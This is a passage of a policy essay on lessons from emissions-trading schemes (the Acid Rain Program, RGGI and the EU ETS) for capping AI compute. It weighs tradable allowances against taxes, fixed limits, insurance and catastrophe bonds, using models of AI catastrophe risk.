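Hurricanes and damaged railway lines contributed to the 2005 price peak by disrupting supplies of gas and low-sulphur coal. The price then fell as the EPA announced that it would re-examine the rule and traders began to expect lawsuits. North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued in June 2006. The states argued that the Clean Air Act obliges each state to prevent pollution that stops another from meeting air standards, and that unlimited trading across state lines could not guarantee this. Their argument rested on the problem described earlier, that a ton does more harm in some places than in others.

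The federal appeals court threw out the whole rule, then let it stand temporarily while the EPA wrote another. The EPA finished the replacement in July 2011, and it gave each state its own cap. Plants in those states had to cut sulphur no matter how many federal allowances they held, so the allowances became nearly useless. Ten thousand saved allowances were worth $12 million at the peak and $5,600 in 2012.

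Emissions kept falling during the price collapse and reached 5.1 million tons in 2010, far below the program's cap of 8.95 million. So the collapse did no visible harm to the air, but it wiped out the reward for companies that had cut emissions early and saved their allowances. Schmalensee and Stavins think it may also have made investors trust future schemes less. The EPA would probably have had a stronger case in court if Congress had given it the power to tighten the original cap.

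### States that left RGGI and came back

RGGI lasts only as long as its member states choose to stay. New Jersey was a founding member, but Governor Chris Christie announced in May 2011 that it would leave. *New Jersey Governor Announces Withdrawal from RGGI* (Ciardullo, 2011) explains that the memorandum the states had signed gave him the authority to withdraw. He gave formal notice in late November, and the state left about a month later. It returned in January 2020.

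To reassure the market, the other states kept accepting allowances that New Jersey had issued, according to RGGI's *New Jersey Participation*. This protected companies that had bought them, whereas holders of sulphur allowances had no such protection. It also left spare New Jersey allowances in circulation when the state's own plants no longer needed any. These did little harm while RGGI's cap was loose, but they would have weakened a tight cap.

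Virginia joined RGGI in 2021 under Democrats, left at the end of 2023 under the Republican governor Glenn Youngkin, and rejoined on 1 July 2026 under the Democrat Abigail Spanberger. A judge had ruled the withdrawal illegal, but the state stayed out during the appeal. Inside Climate News' *Virginia’s Long-Awaited Return to RGGI Comes With New Challenges* reports that Virginia's power sector emitted 32.7 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2020, 25.5 million in 2023 and 33.3 million in 2025. The fall and rebound match the state's membership, but data centres were also raising demand for electricity, and we can't tell from these totals how much each contributed. Some of the earlier fall may have been leakage. Dominion, the state's largest utility, found in its own modelling that allowance costs would lead it to run its plants less and buy more power from elsewhere.

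Pennsylvania would have been RGGI's largest emitter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Northeastern Climate Pact's Growth Stalls as Pennsylvania Exits*, but it never took part in an auction. Governor Tom Wolf began the process of joining by executive order in 2019. A court blocked the resulting regulation in July 2022 and ruled in 2023 that it was a tax, which only the legislature could impose. In November 2025 Wolf's successor, Josh Shapiro, agreed to repeal it in order to pass an overdue budget. Opponents had argued that joining would close coal plants and raise electricity bills. The Allegheny Front's *Pennsylvania ends attempt at CO2 regulation* notes that plants closed and bills rose anyway, while the state collected no auction money to ease either problem.

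Yet RGGI as a whole is getting stricter. Its 11 members have agreed to tighten the cap from 2027. New York finished its new rules in August 2026 (Courtin, *States are moving forward to strengthen the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*, 2026), and Connecticut's legislative review committee approved that state's version in November (Newsroom America, *Lamont, Cimino Applaud Legislative Approval of Updated RGGI Rules*, 2026).

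Allowances in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative sold for $37.65 at the September auction. It was the first auction to raise over $1 billion, according to *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026). Virginia rejoined while the price was at a record high, and New Jersey left when allowances cost about $2, so price alone doesn't explain which states stay.

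### The EU's 2026 review

The EU's cap falls each year by a fixed amount, currently due to be 4.4% of a historical baseline. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed lowering that percentage to 3.7% for 2031–2035 and 1.7% from 2036. Graichen and colleagues calculate that this change would delay the cap's approach to zero from 2039 to 2048 and add 1.6 billion allowances in the 2030s, an increase of 45%. The Commission would also auction 250 million allowances on top of the cap to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

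The decline is slower partly because the climate target is weaker. The EU still aims to cut net emissions by 90% from 1990 levels by 2040, but international credits may now supply five percentage points of that. If good enough credits aren't available, the yearly reduction from 2036 would be 2.7% instead of 1.7%.

The Commission also wants to phase out free allowances more slowly for industries that the border charge protects, finishing in 2038 instead of 2034. Companies would receive a fifth of their free allowances only after carrying out approved investments in cleaner production. A separate provisional deal in November provides about 121 million free allowances in 2026–2030 as a "safety cushion" for energy-intensive industries at risk of moving abroad, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026).

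Peter Liese, the German conservative who leads Parliament's work on the reform, thinks the cap still falls too fast and planned to propose allowing higher emissions until 2035, according to Euractiv's *Un député européen souhaite faciliter la décarbonisation industrielle à court terme*. The Commission had cited high and volatile energy prices to justify its April proposal to stop cancelling surplus allowances, but lawmakers chose to keep cancellation and raise its threshold.

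Other governments are pushing the opposite way. Eight countries warned in November that further delay to the EU's expanded carbon market would prolong dependence on imported fossil fuels and endanger clean investment, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026). The main reform, which is not yet law, survived an important vote in Parliament in early December, but Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) reports continuing opposition on the centre-right.

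Even critics of a slower decline have published findings that lend it some support. Sandbag modelled a future in which EU emissions fall by 85% by 2040 and found that companies would end up 363 million allowances short under the existing rules (*EU ETS review*, 2026). Graichen and colleagues also find that the proposed cap for 2035 would be slightly stricter than the EU's international climate pledge requires.

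But both analyses warn that the whole package would create a new surplus. Sandbag estimates it at 1.54 billion allowances in 2040, or 5.6 times that year's emissions. About 440 million of these would come from ending cancellation, but cancellation will continue with a higher threshold, so the surplus should be between 1.1 billion and 1.54 billion.

Graichen and colleagues estimate that the supply of allowances in the 2030s would exceed emissions consistent with the 2040 target by 35%. Their estimate assumes that cancellation ends, and it includes about a billion allowances in the reserve, many of which might never return to the market. Without the reserve allowances, the excess is about 17%. If cheap allowances led companies to emit more, the surplus would shrink, but the EU would miss its target. Sandbag expects something like this, with emissions falling by about 75% instead of 85%.

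Despite these disputes, the EU system has lasted for more than two decades, through a financial crisis, a price close to zero and a pandemic. Lawmakers raised the cap's yearly reduction from 1.74% in 2013 to 2.2% in 2021 and 4.3% in 2024, agreed to cancel surplus allowances, and added shipping in 2024. Even the Commission's proposal would keep lowering the cap every year. So governments don't always abandon a cap when it becomes expensive. In the EU they have repeatedly bargained over it, and for most of its history the result has been a tighter cap.

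### How long repairs take

The EU's success came slowly, which matters more for AI than for carbon.

| Repair or change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| EU: from launch to a working reserve | 14 years (2005–2019) |
| RGGI: from the first cap to one near actual emissions | 5 years (2009–2014) |
| Sulphur: from the court ruling to the final replacement rule | 3 years (2008–2011) |
| EU reserve: from a recession to the end of the first adjustment | At least 20 months |
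| EU: from the cancellation proposal to Parliament's approval | 7 months (April–November 2026) |

The final stage of AI development lasts only 18 months in the AI Futures Project's example. That figure is the group's judgment, and the real period could be much longer or shorter. The EU's emissions trading system took more than nine times as long to get from its launch to a working reserve. It is slightly fairer to count from 2009, when the large surplus began to build up, but the reserve still took a decade from then.

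Only the last change in the table would fit within 18 months, and it altered a single number in an existing law. Even seven months could be too long, because Parliament would approve a correction proposed in the twelfth month after the stage had ended. In Gan's racing model, three quarters of the danger comes in the final three months.

Governments can move faster in an emergency. Southern California's regulator took the largest power plants out of its market within about a year of the price spike. But that intervention relieved companies of a high price, and the EU's seven-month change also loosened its rules. These are only two cases, but they suggest that regulators should expect relief to come sooner than tightening.

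### Pressure on an AI cap

Rivalry with China would be the strongest argument for suspending an American cap. A steelmaker that pays for carbon loses customers over several years, while a government may fear losing a military advantage if its AI development is delayed by a few months. With an American lead of four to eight months, even a mistaken report that a Chinese lab had caught up could start a campaign for suspension. An agreement with China would reduce this pressure, but either side might leave if it suspected the other of cheating.

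Companies have also invested heavily in data centres, assuming they will be free to use them. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of chips and buildings that last five years. These lose $20 billion of value a year whether or not the company uses them. A cap that leaves a fifth of them idle wastes $4 billion a year, and the company could profitably spend a large share of that on lobbying. A cap on training alone would cost less, since the company could use the chips to serve customers. Announcing limits before companies build would also reduce the loss, though much of the building is already under way.

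Having only a few large companies makes lobbying easier. An AI developer that is one of five may keep a fifth or more of the benefit from a looser cap, whereas nearly all of the benefit would go to others if one of 12,000 European sites campaigned for one. But the developers' interests differ. Under risk weights, a lab with strong safeguards would gain an advantage from a tight cap and might defend it.

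Companies that own saved emissions allowances also defend the cap, because they lose money if it loosens. An AI scheme would have fewer such defenders if its allowances expired quickly, as they probably should to prevent sudden bursts of training. This may not matter much, since the owners of sulphur allowances couldn't save that market.

AI companies' promises are easier to abandon than any of these laws. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it needed nobody's permission to do so. Any company could likewise leave the White House accord, which is voluntary. Anthropic's decision is good evidence against relying on one company to restrain itself while its rivals continue. It is weaker evidence against a legal cap, which would also restrain rivals and so remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. A company may therefore accept a cap even if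 it is unwilling to pause alone.

### Automatic rules, shared revenue and legal form

Automatic rules protect a cap by keeping it in force when lawmakers do nothing. The EU's cap falls each year unless lawmakers agree to change it, so the decline continues if they deadlock. The proposed switch to a 2.7% reduction if suitable credits aren't available works similarly. An AI law could set a cap that tightens by default and let the regulator lower it further on its own authority, a power the EPA lacked. Raising the cap could require a vote of the legislature and a waiting period of a few months, long enough for assessors to report on the danger. But if the default path proved unbearably strict, the legislature might suspend the whole scheme.

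Sharing the revenue gives voters a reason to keep a cap. New Hampshire returns almost all its RGGI money to residents through their electricity bills, nearly $61 million in 2024, or a little over $40 each. *Climate cash is about to pour into East Coast states. Here's why* (Aton and Zhang, 2026) credits this with helping the program survive there, although Republicans have controlled the state government since 2021. The legislature recently voted to stay in RGGI.

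Virginia took in nearly $830 million during its first membership but set it aside for energy efficiency and flood protection, which most residents would have noticed less than a rebate. As of July 2026, about 72% of the efficiency money was still unspent, according to figures in Inside Climate News. The state now plans to return 45% of its revenue to households and small businesses. Allowances should add $10 to $13 a month to the average Dominion customer's bill, up from about $4 before. Because large users such as data centres pay for allowances but don't receive the rebate, some households could come out ahead.

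*AI 2040* similarly proposes a dividend for citizens. The danger is that voters and politicians come to depend on the money and care less about the limit. Suppose allowances sell for $70 million each under a cap of 30 and $50 million each under a cap of 50. The tighter cap raises $2.1 billion and the looser one $2.5 billion, so a government short of cash would be tempted to loosen the cap. Giving control of the cap to a body that doesn't receive the revenue would reduce this temptation.

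A cap is more secure when a legislature enacts it, because a governor or president can often undo what a predecessor did alone. Pennsylvania's regulation was vulnerable in court because the legislature had never approved the charge. Virginia's Democrats learned from such cases and secured the state's return to RGGI through both the budget and a separate law. *Virginia Democrats follow through on RGGI return* (Aton, 2026) calls this a "belt-and-suspenders strategy." Congress should likewise establish an American AI cap through a law that explicitly authorizes auctions, risk weights and later reductions. An executive order would be quicker, but the next president could revoke it, as Trump did with the 2023 order on AI reporting.

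A statute isn't permanent either, and broad initial support offers limited protection. The Senate passed the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments 89 to 11, with similar support from both parties. Schmalensee and Stavins describe how conservatives later attacked cap-and-trade as "cap-and-tax", although Republican administrations had developed it. In 2009, only 4% of House Republicans voted for a carbon cap.

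The EU system is harder to repeal because its member governments and Parliament must agree on changes, but the same requirement slowed efforts to fix it. An AI treaty would face a more severe version of this problem. If members could leave at a month's notice, as New Jersey did, companies would have little reason to rely on the limit. If leaving took two years, a government that regretted joining might break the agreement. A treaty could instead let inspectors stay for a time after a member gave notice, so that the others would at least know whether that member had begun a large training run.

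## Choosing between tradable allowances, fixed limits and a price

A tradable cap is hard to set and maintain, so a government should ask whether another policy would work better. It could tax each unit of compute and let companies decide how much to use, give each company a fixed limit and forbid trading, or require companies to insure against the damage they might do.

### When to fix a quantity and when to fix a price

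A regulator that knew exactly what it would cost companies to cut pollution could get the same cuts from a tax as from a cap. The choice matters when the regulator is unsure, because a tax fixes what companies pay to pollute but leaves total emissions uncertain, while a cap fixes the total but leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows that uncertainty about the total does more harm if the damage per tonne rises faster as emissions grow than the cost per tonne rises as companies cut more. The regulator should then set a cap. If the cost rises faster, it should set a tax.

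Suppose a regulator aims for a cut of 50 tonnes because it expects the 50th tonne to cost 50 to cut and to prevent 50 of damage. Each further tonne costs 1 more to cut than the one before. But the true cost of cutting each tonne is equally likely to be 20 higher or 20 lower than the regulator expects. Under a cap, companies cut 50 tonnes either way. Under a tax of 50 per tonne, they cut 30 tonnes if costs are high and 70 if costs are low. The table shows the average loss compared with the best choice for the true costs.

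| How damage behaves | Loss under a cap | Loss under a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra tonne emitted does 4 more damage than the last | 40 | 640 |
| Each extra tonne emitted does 0.25 more damage than the last | 160 | 10 |

In general, the tax's advantage over the cap is *v*(*c* − *d*)/(2*c*²), where *v* is the average squared error in the cost estimate (400 in the example), and *c* and *d* are the rates at which cost and damage per tonne rise.

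Uncertainty about damage affects the choice between a tax and a cap only if the cost of cutting back tends to be high when damage is high, which makes a cap more attractive. This is probably true of AI, because a discovery that made AI much more powerful would make each unit of compute both more valuable to labs and more dangerous. Under a tax, labs would respond by using more compute when they should use less.

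For carbon dioxide, economists have usually favoured a tax. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere, so each tonne released in that time does about the same damage. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimate that a price on greenhouse gases would produce several times the net benefit of a quantity limit.

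Compute is different because it grows so fast. If it doubles every six months, companies will use three times as much in the next year as in all earlier years combined, so a government can't assume that each unit will stay equally dangerous while a tax rate is in force.

### Catastrophes and thresholds

A cap seems better than a price if catastrophe follows once a threshold is crossed. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for each flight would attract the cheapest providers, but too few planes might come. Commanding the required number of planes to fly would waste some money but avoid a disaster. A limit on AI would be equally sensible if governments knew how much compute it took to produce a model that nobody could control.

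Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested this reasoning in a model of the climate and the economy. With ordinary damage, in which six degrees of warming costs 4.9% of world output, the best tax brought gains of nearly $350 billion and the best cap only $70 billion. He then made the damage much steeper beyond three degrees, so that six degrees cost 45% of output or more. The cap could then do better than the tax, but never by more than 10%, because nearly all the benefit came from avoiding the catastrophe, and a high enough tax also did that.

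The cap's advantage in Pizer's model depends on knowing where the threshold is. If catastrophic damage could begin anywhere within a wide range of temperatures, expected damage rises smoothly and the advantage disappears. A cap on emissions also doesn't guarantee a particular temperature, because in the model, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the world by anything from about 1.5 to 4.4 degrees.

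Both problems are probably worse for a compute cap. Nobody knows how much compute would make a loss of control likely, and the amount shrinks as methods improve. So a compute cap would not guarantee safety, although it may be better than nothing.

Putting the limit in the right place matters far more than meeting it cheaply. Suppose trading saves AI companies $2 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, which is a low figure for anything close to extinction. If a badly placed limit raised the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, it would add $2 billion a year in expected losses and cancel the whole saving.

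A high tax might be a worse substitute for a cap in AI than Pizer's result suggests, because a government would have to guess how much labs would pay to win a race. In the earlier auction example, a lab would pay up to $120 million for a unit of compute, mostly for a better chance of winning, while a university would pay $50 million. A tax of $60 million per unit would stop the university but not the lab. A quantity limit would at least slow the labs, however much they were willing to pay.

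### Whether the limit should be tradable

Trading saves money only if companies' costs differ, and AI labs may be too alike for it to save much. Weitzman's equations for several producers imply that the saving shrinks as the producers' costs become more closely correlated. If labs' costs had a correlation of 0.9 because they use similar chips and methods, trading would save a tenth of what it would if their costs were unrelated.

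Trading can also do harm if a cut at one company doesn't make up for an increase at another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can then be better than tradable ones, even if companies trade at rates that reflect the expected benefit of a cut at each company.

A lab that buys another's compute may be able to train a more dangerous model than either could have trained alone. A fixed limit for each lab, if set low enough, would prevent this.

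### Repaying an overshoot

Emissions programs can tolerate mistakes because companies can make up for them later. In the Acid Rain Program, they did so with the next year's allowances. This works even better for carbon dioxide, since releasing a tonne this year and cutting an extra tonne next year leaves almost the same amount in the air.

Suppose a lab may add 0.01 of hazard a month, but assessors discover that it added 0.05 in March. If it then adds none for four months, its total over the five months is what the rules allowed. But the lab can offset the excess only if March passed without a catastrophe. If it had added 0.5 instead, it would have used more than four years of allowances, and the chance of a catastrophe in March would have been 39%. Even a lab that offset all of its excess would still have the dangerous model, and so might anyone who had stolen a copy.

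Letting companies borrow from future allowances is therefore a bad idea for catastrophic risk. Weitzman's 2018 paper casts doubt on borrowing even for pollution. In its two-period model, companies learn their costs before the regulator does and can move allowances between periods. In every case, either a fixed price or a fixed limit for each period does better than this flexibility, and the fixed limit is best when damage rises steeply with emissions.

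### Whether a government can limit both danger and delay

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a government can promise to keep monthly risk below a ceiling without delaying AI so long that a rival catches up. Gan's model assumes that labs follow the rules, unlike the racing model described earlier.

As in the racing model, compute doubles every six months, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the lab divides its compute between customers, safety research and making models more capable. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. At the usual 5% of compute, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the lab devotes all its compute to safety, it learns only 2.7 times as fast, because each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before.

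The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no stage of development may come more than 12 months late, so the lab has at most 30 months. Making the final model safe enough takes about 17 months even if all compute goes to safety. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, this work takes more than 30 months, and no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

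A productivity of 0.57 wouldn't necessarily be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the model. In Gan's workable plan, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety and then follows the original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so making models more capable needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the lab puts the rest into safety.

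This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. If a government could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, a gentler plan would keep both promises, and customers would lose only 4.1%. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's analysis doesn't show whether any plan would work.

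Trading wouldn't lower the 0.57 threshold. It can move permission to take risks from one lab to another, but the labs still need the same safety knowledge before they can run the final model.

Gan also compares a ceiling with fixed shares of compute. The fixed shares apply from the start, and the lab spends 25% of its compute on safety and 7.7% on making models more capable. Under the ceiling, the lab develops at full speed until it reaches the limit, then slows just enough to stay below it and moves the freed compute to safety. The table shows the results if safety research is less productive than assumed. Gan adjusts the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

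| Productivity of safety research | Fixed shares: longest delay | Fixed shares: chance of catastrophe | Ceiling: longest delay | Ceiling: chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 16.4% | 12 months | 64.5% |
| Half | 12 months | 40.3% | 25 months | 81.6% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 59.7% | 52 months | 95.1% |

In theory, when safety research is weak, fixed shares lead to more danger and a ceiling leads to more delay. Here the ceiling leads to both, partly because the lab waits so long before doing more safety work. Small monthly hazards also add up, so over 30 months the ceiling by itself guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe stays below about 77%. Gan points out that a limit on total hazard would bound that chance directly, as the expiring risk allowances described earlier would.

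The result for half productivity depends on whether Gan adjusts the hazards. Without the adjustment, the chance of catastrophe is 93.5% at full speed and 88.1% under the ceiling, but the ceiling delays development by almost 33 months. If safety research achieved nothing, fixed shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models in use.

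These results rest on the generous assumptions that labs comply, assessors measure hazard correctly, compute keeps growing regardless of the rules, and knowledge from early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the plan of learning first would need slightly more productive safety research than Gan assumes.

The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan cites other forecasts of 5% to 25%, though some cover different periods and events. With a lower figure, Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion, so the 0.57 and the 0.69 would stay the same. If the government kept the same ceiling instead, both numbers would change because the lab would need less safety knowledge to meet it.

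### Taxes, insurance and bonds

Other schemes put a price on danger without setting a total.

| | What the rules fix | Who suffers if assessors underestimate the danger | What trading adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradable compute allowances | Total compute | The public | Lower costs, but the highest bidder may be a careless lab |
| Ceiling for each company | Each company's assessed risk | The public | Nothing, because companies can't trade |
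| Compute tax | The price of a unit of compute | The public | Nothing, because a single tax rate already favours the cheapest cuts |
| Mandatory insurance | The minimum cover | The insurer up to the policy limit, then victims and taxpayers | Insurers can share large losses with other insurers |
| Catastrophe bonds | The money investors put up | Investors up to that amount, then victims and taxpayers | A market price for the risk |

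If limiting computing costs more than the government expected, companies and their customers bear the extra cost under allowances or a fixed limit. Under a tax, companies can pay and carry on, so the government's error leads to more computing and more risk.

Taxes are easier to introduce than most of the alternatives. Faivre and Cen note that governments already have tax offices and auditors, and that the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority. Virginia lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Bornstein and Bedi also mention a "token tax" on the text and other output AI companies sell. Companies can't hoard a tax or corner the market in it, as they can with allowances, and the tax rate doesn't collapse in a recession, as allowance prices can.

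A tax could also depend on risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the expected damage. Suppose officials estimate that a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and experts think a run has a 0.1% chance of causing one. The fee would be $10 billion. If the true chance were 1%, the fee should have been $100 billion, and the public would bear the difference.

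Trout would get the estimates from a yearly survey of independent experts and developers. Respondents would also predict each other's answers, and would earn more for answers that turned out more common than predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty when most others answer honestly. The government could leave out a developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee. But the survey can't correct a mistake that most experts share, and the government would still have to put a price on human extinction.

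Ordinary liability law doesn't make companies careful enough about very large losses, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $500 billion with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage creates an expected loss of $50 billion, but its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. Insurance can help if the insurer inspects the company and charges more for bad practices, but it can also make the company careless, because the insurer pays for the damage.

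Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that an insurance requirement would work best if it applied only to a few leading developers and only to catastrophes, with one specialized insurer covering them all, ideally one they owned together. Without competitors, that insurer wouldn't have to underprice the risk to win customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Even a good insurer would have little reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

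Catastrophe bonds raise the money from investors. Under the proposal in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), investors would put money into a fund and receive yearly payments from an AI developer. If a specified disaster occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. The article suggests payments of 10% to 14% a year, with safer developers paying less. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

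That is tiny compared with the possible damage, and $10 million a year is a weak incentive for a large lab. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) warns that a trigger can also miss the losses it was meant to cover, and gives the CrowdStrike incident as an example. AI Frontiers argues that the bonds would also make extinction less likely. They might do so if the same precautions prevent both smaller disasters and extinction, but investors, like insurers, have little reason to charge for the risk of extinction itself.

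### Where trading has the most to offer

Trading offers lower costs, a public price and, if the government auctions the allowances, revenue. The government can see from the price how much companies would pay to do a little more of the limited activity. A sudden rise in the price of compute allowances might be the first public sign that a lab had found a valuable new method. A tax also raises money, but its rate doesn't show how much companies would pay to do more. A fixed limit for each company neither raises money nor provides this information.

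These advantages matter most for harms that happen often, that auditors can measure and that companies can make up for later. Electricity use and the emissions it causes are the clearest cases, because meters record the electricity and a data centre that uses too much this year can use less next year. A well-designed version of Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, with a fixed total, would be much better suited to limiting these harms than to preventing a catastrophe.

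Fraud is a harder case, but trading might work if courts or banks could reliably link losses to particular AI systems. The companies that could prevent fraud most cheaply would then do most of the prevention. A company that went over its limit could compensate victims and surrender extra allowances.

Taxes and tradable allowances don't suit every frequent harm. Faivre and Cen think violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for a tax. The objection applies even more strongly to allowances, since a government shouldn't sell permission to discriminate.

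A government can combine these tools. Weitzman's 2018 paper notes that a price combined with upper and lower limits on quantity does at least as well as either tool alone, if the regulator sets it well. For AI, each lab could have a firm limit on risk that it couldn't pay to exceed, and pay a tax or buy allowances for the computing it did within that limit. If the tax or allowance price were too low, labs would use more compute than the government intended, but the limit on risk would still apply.
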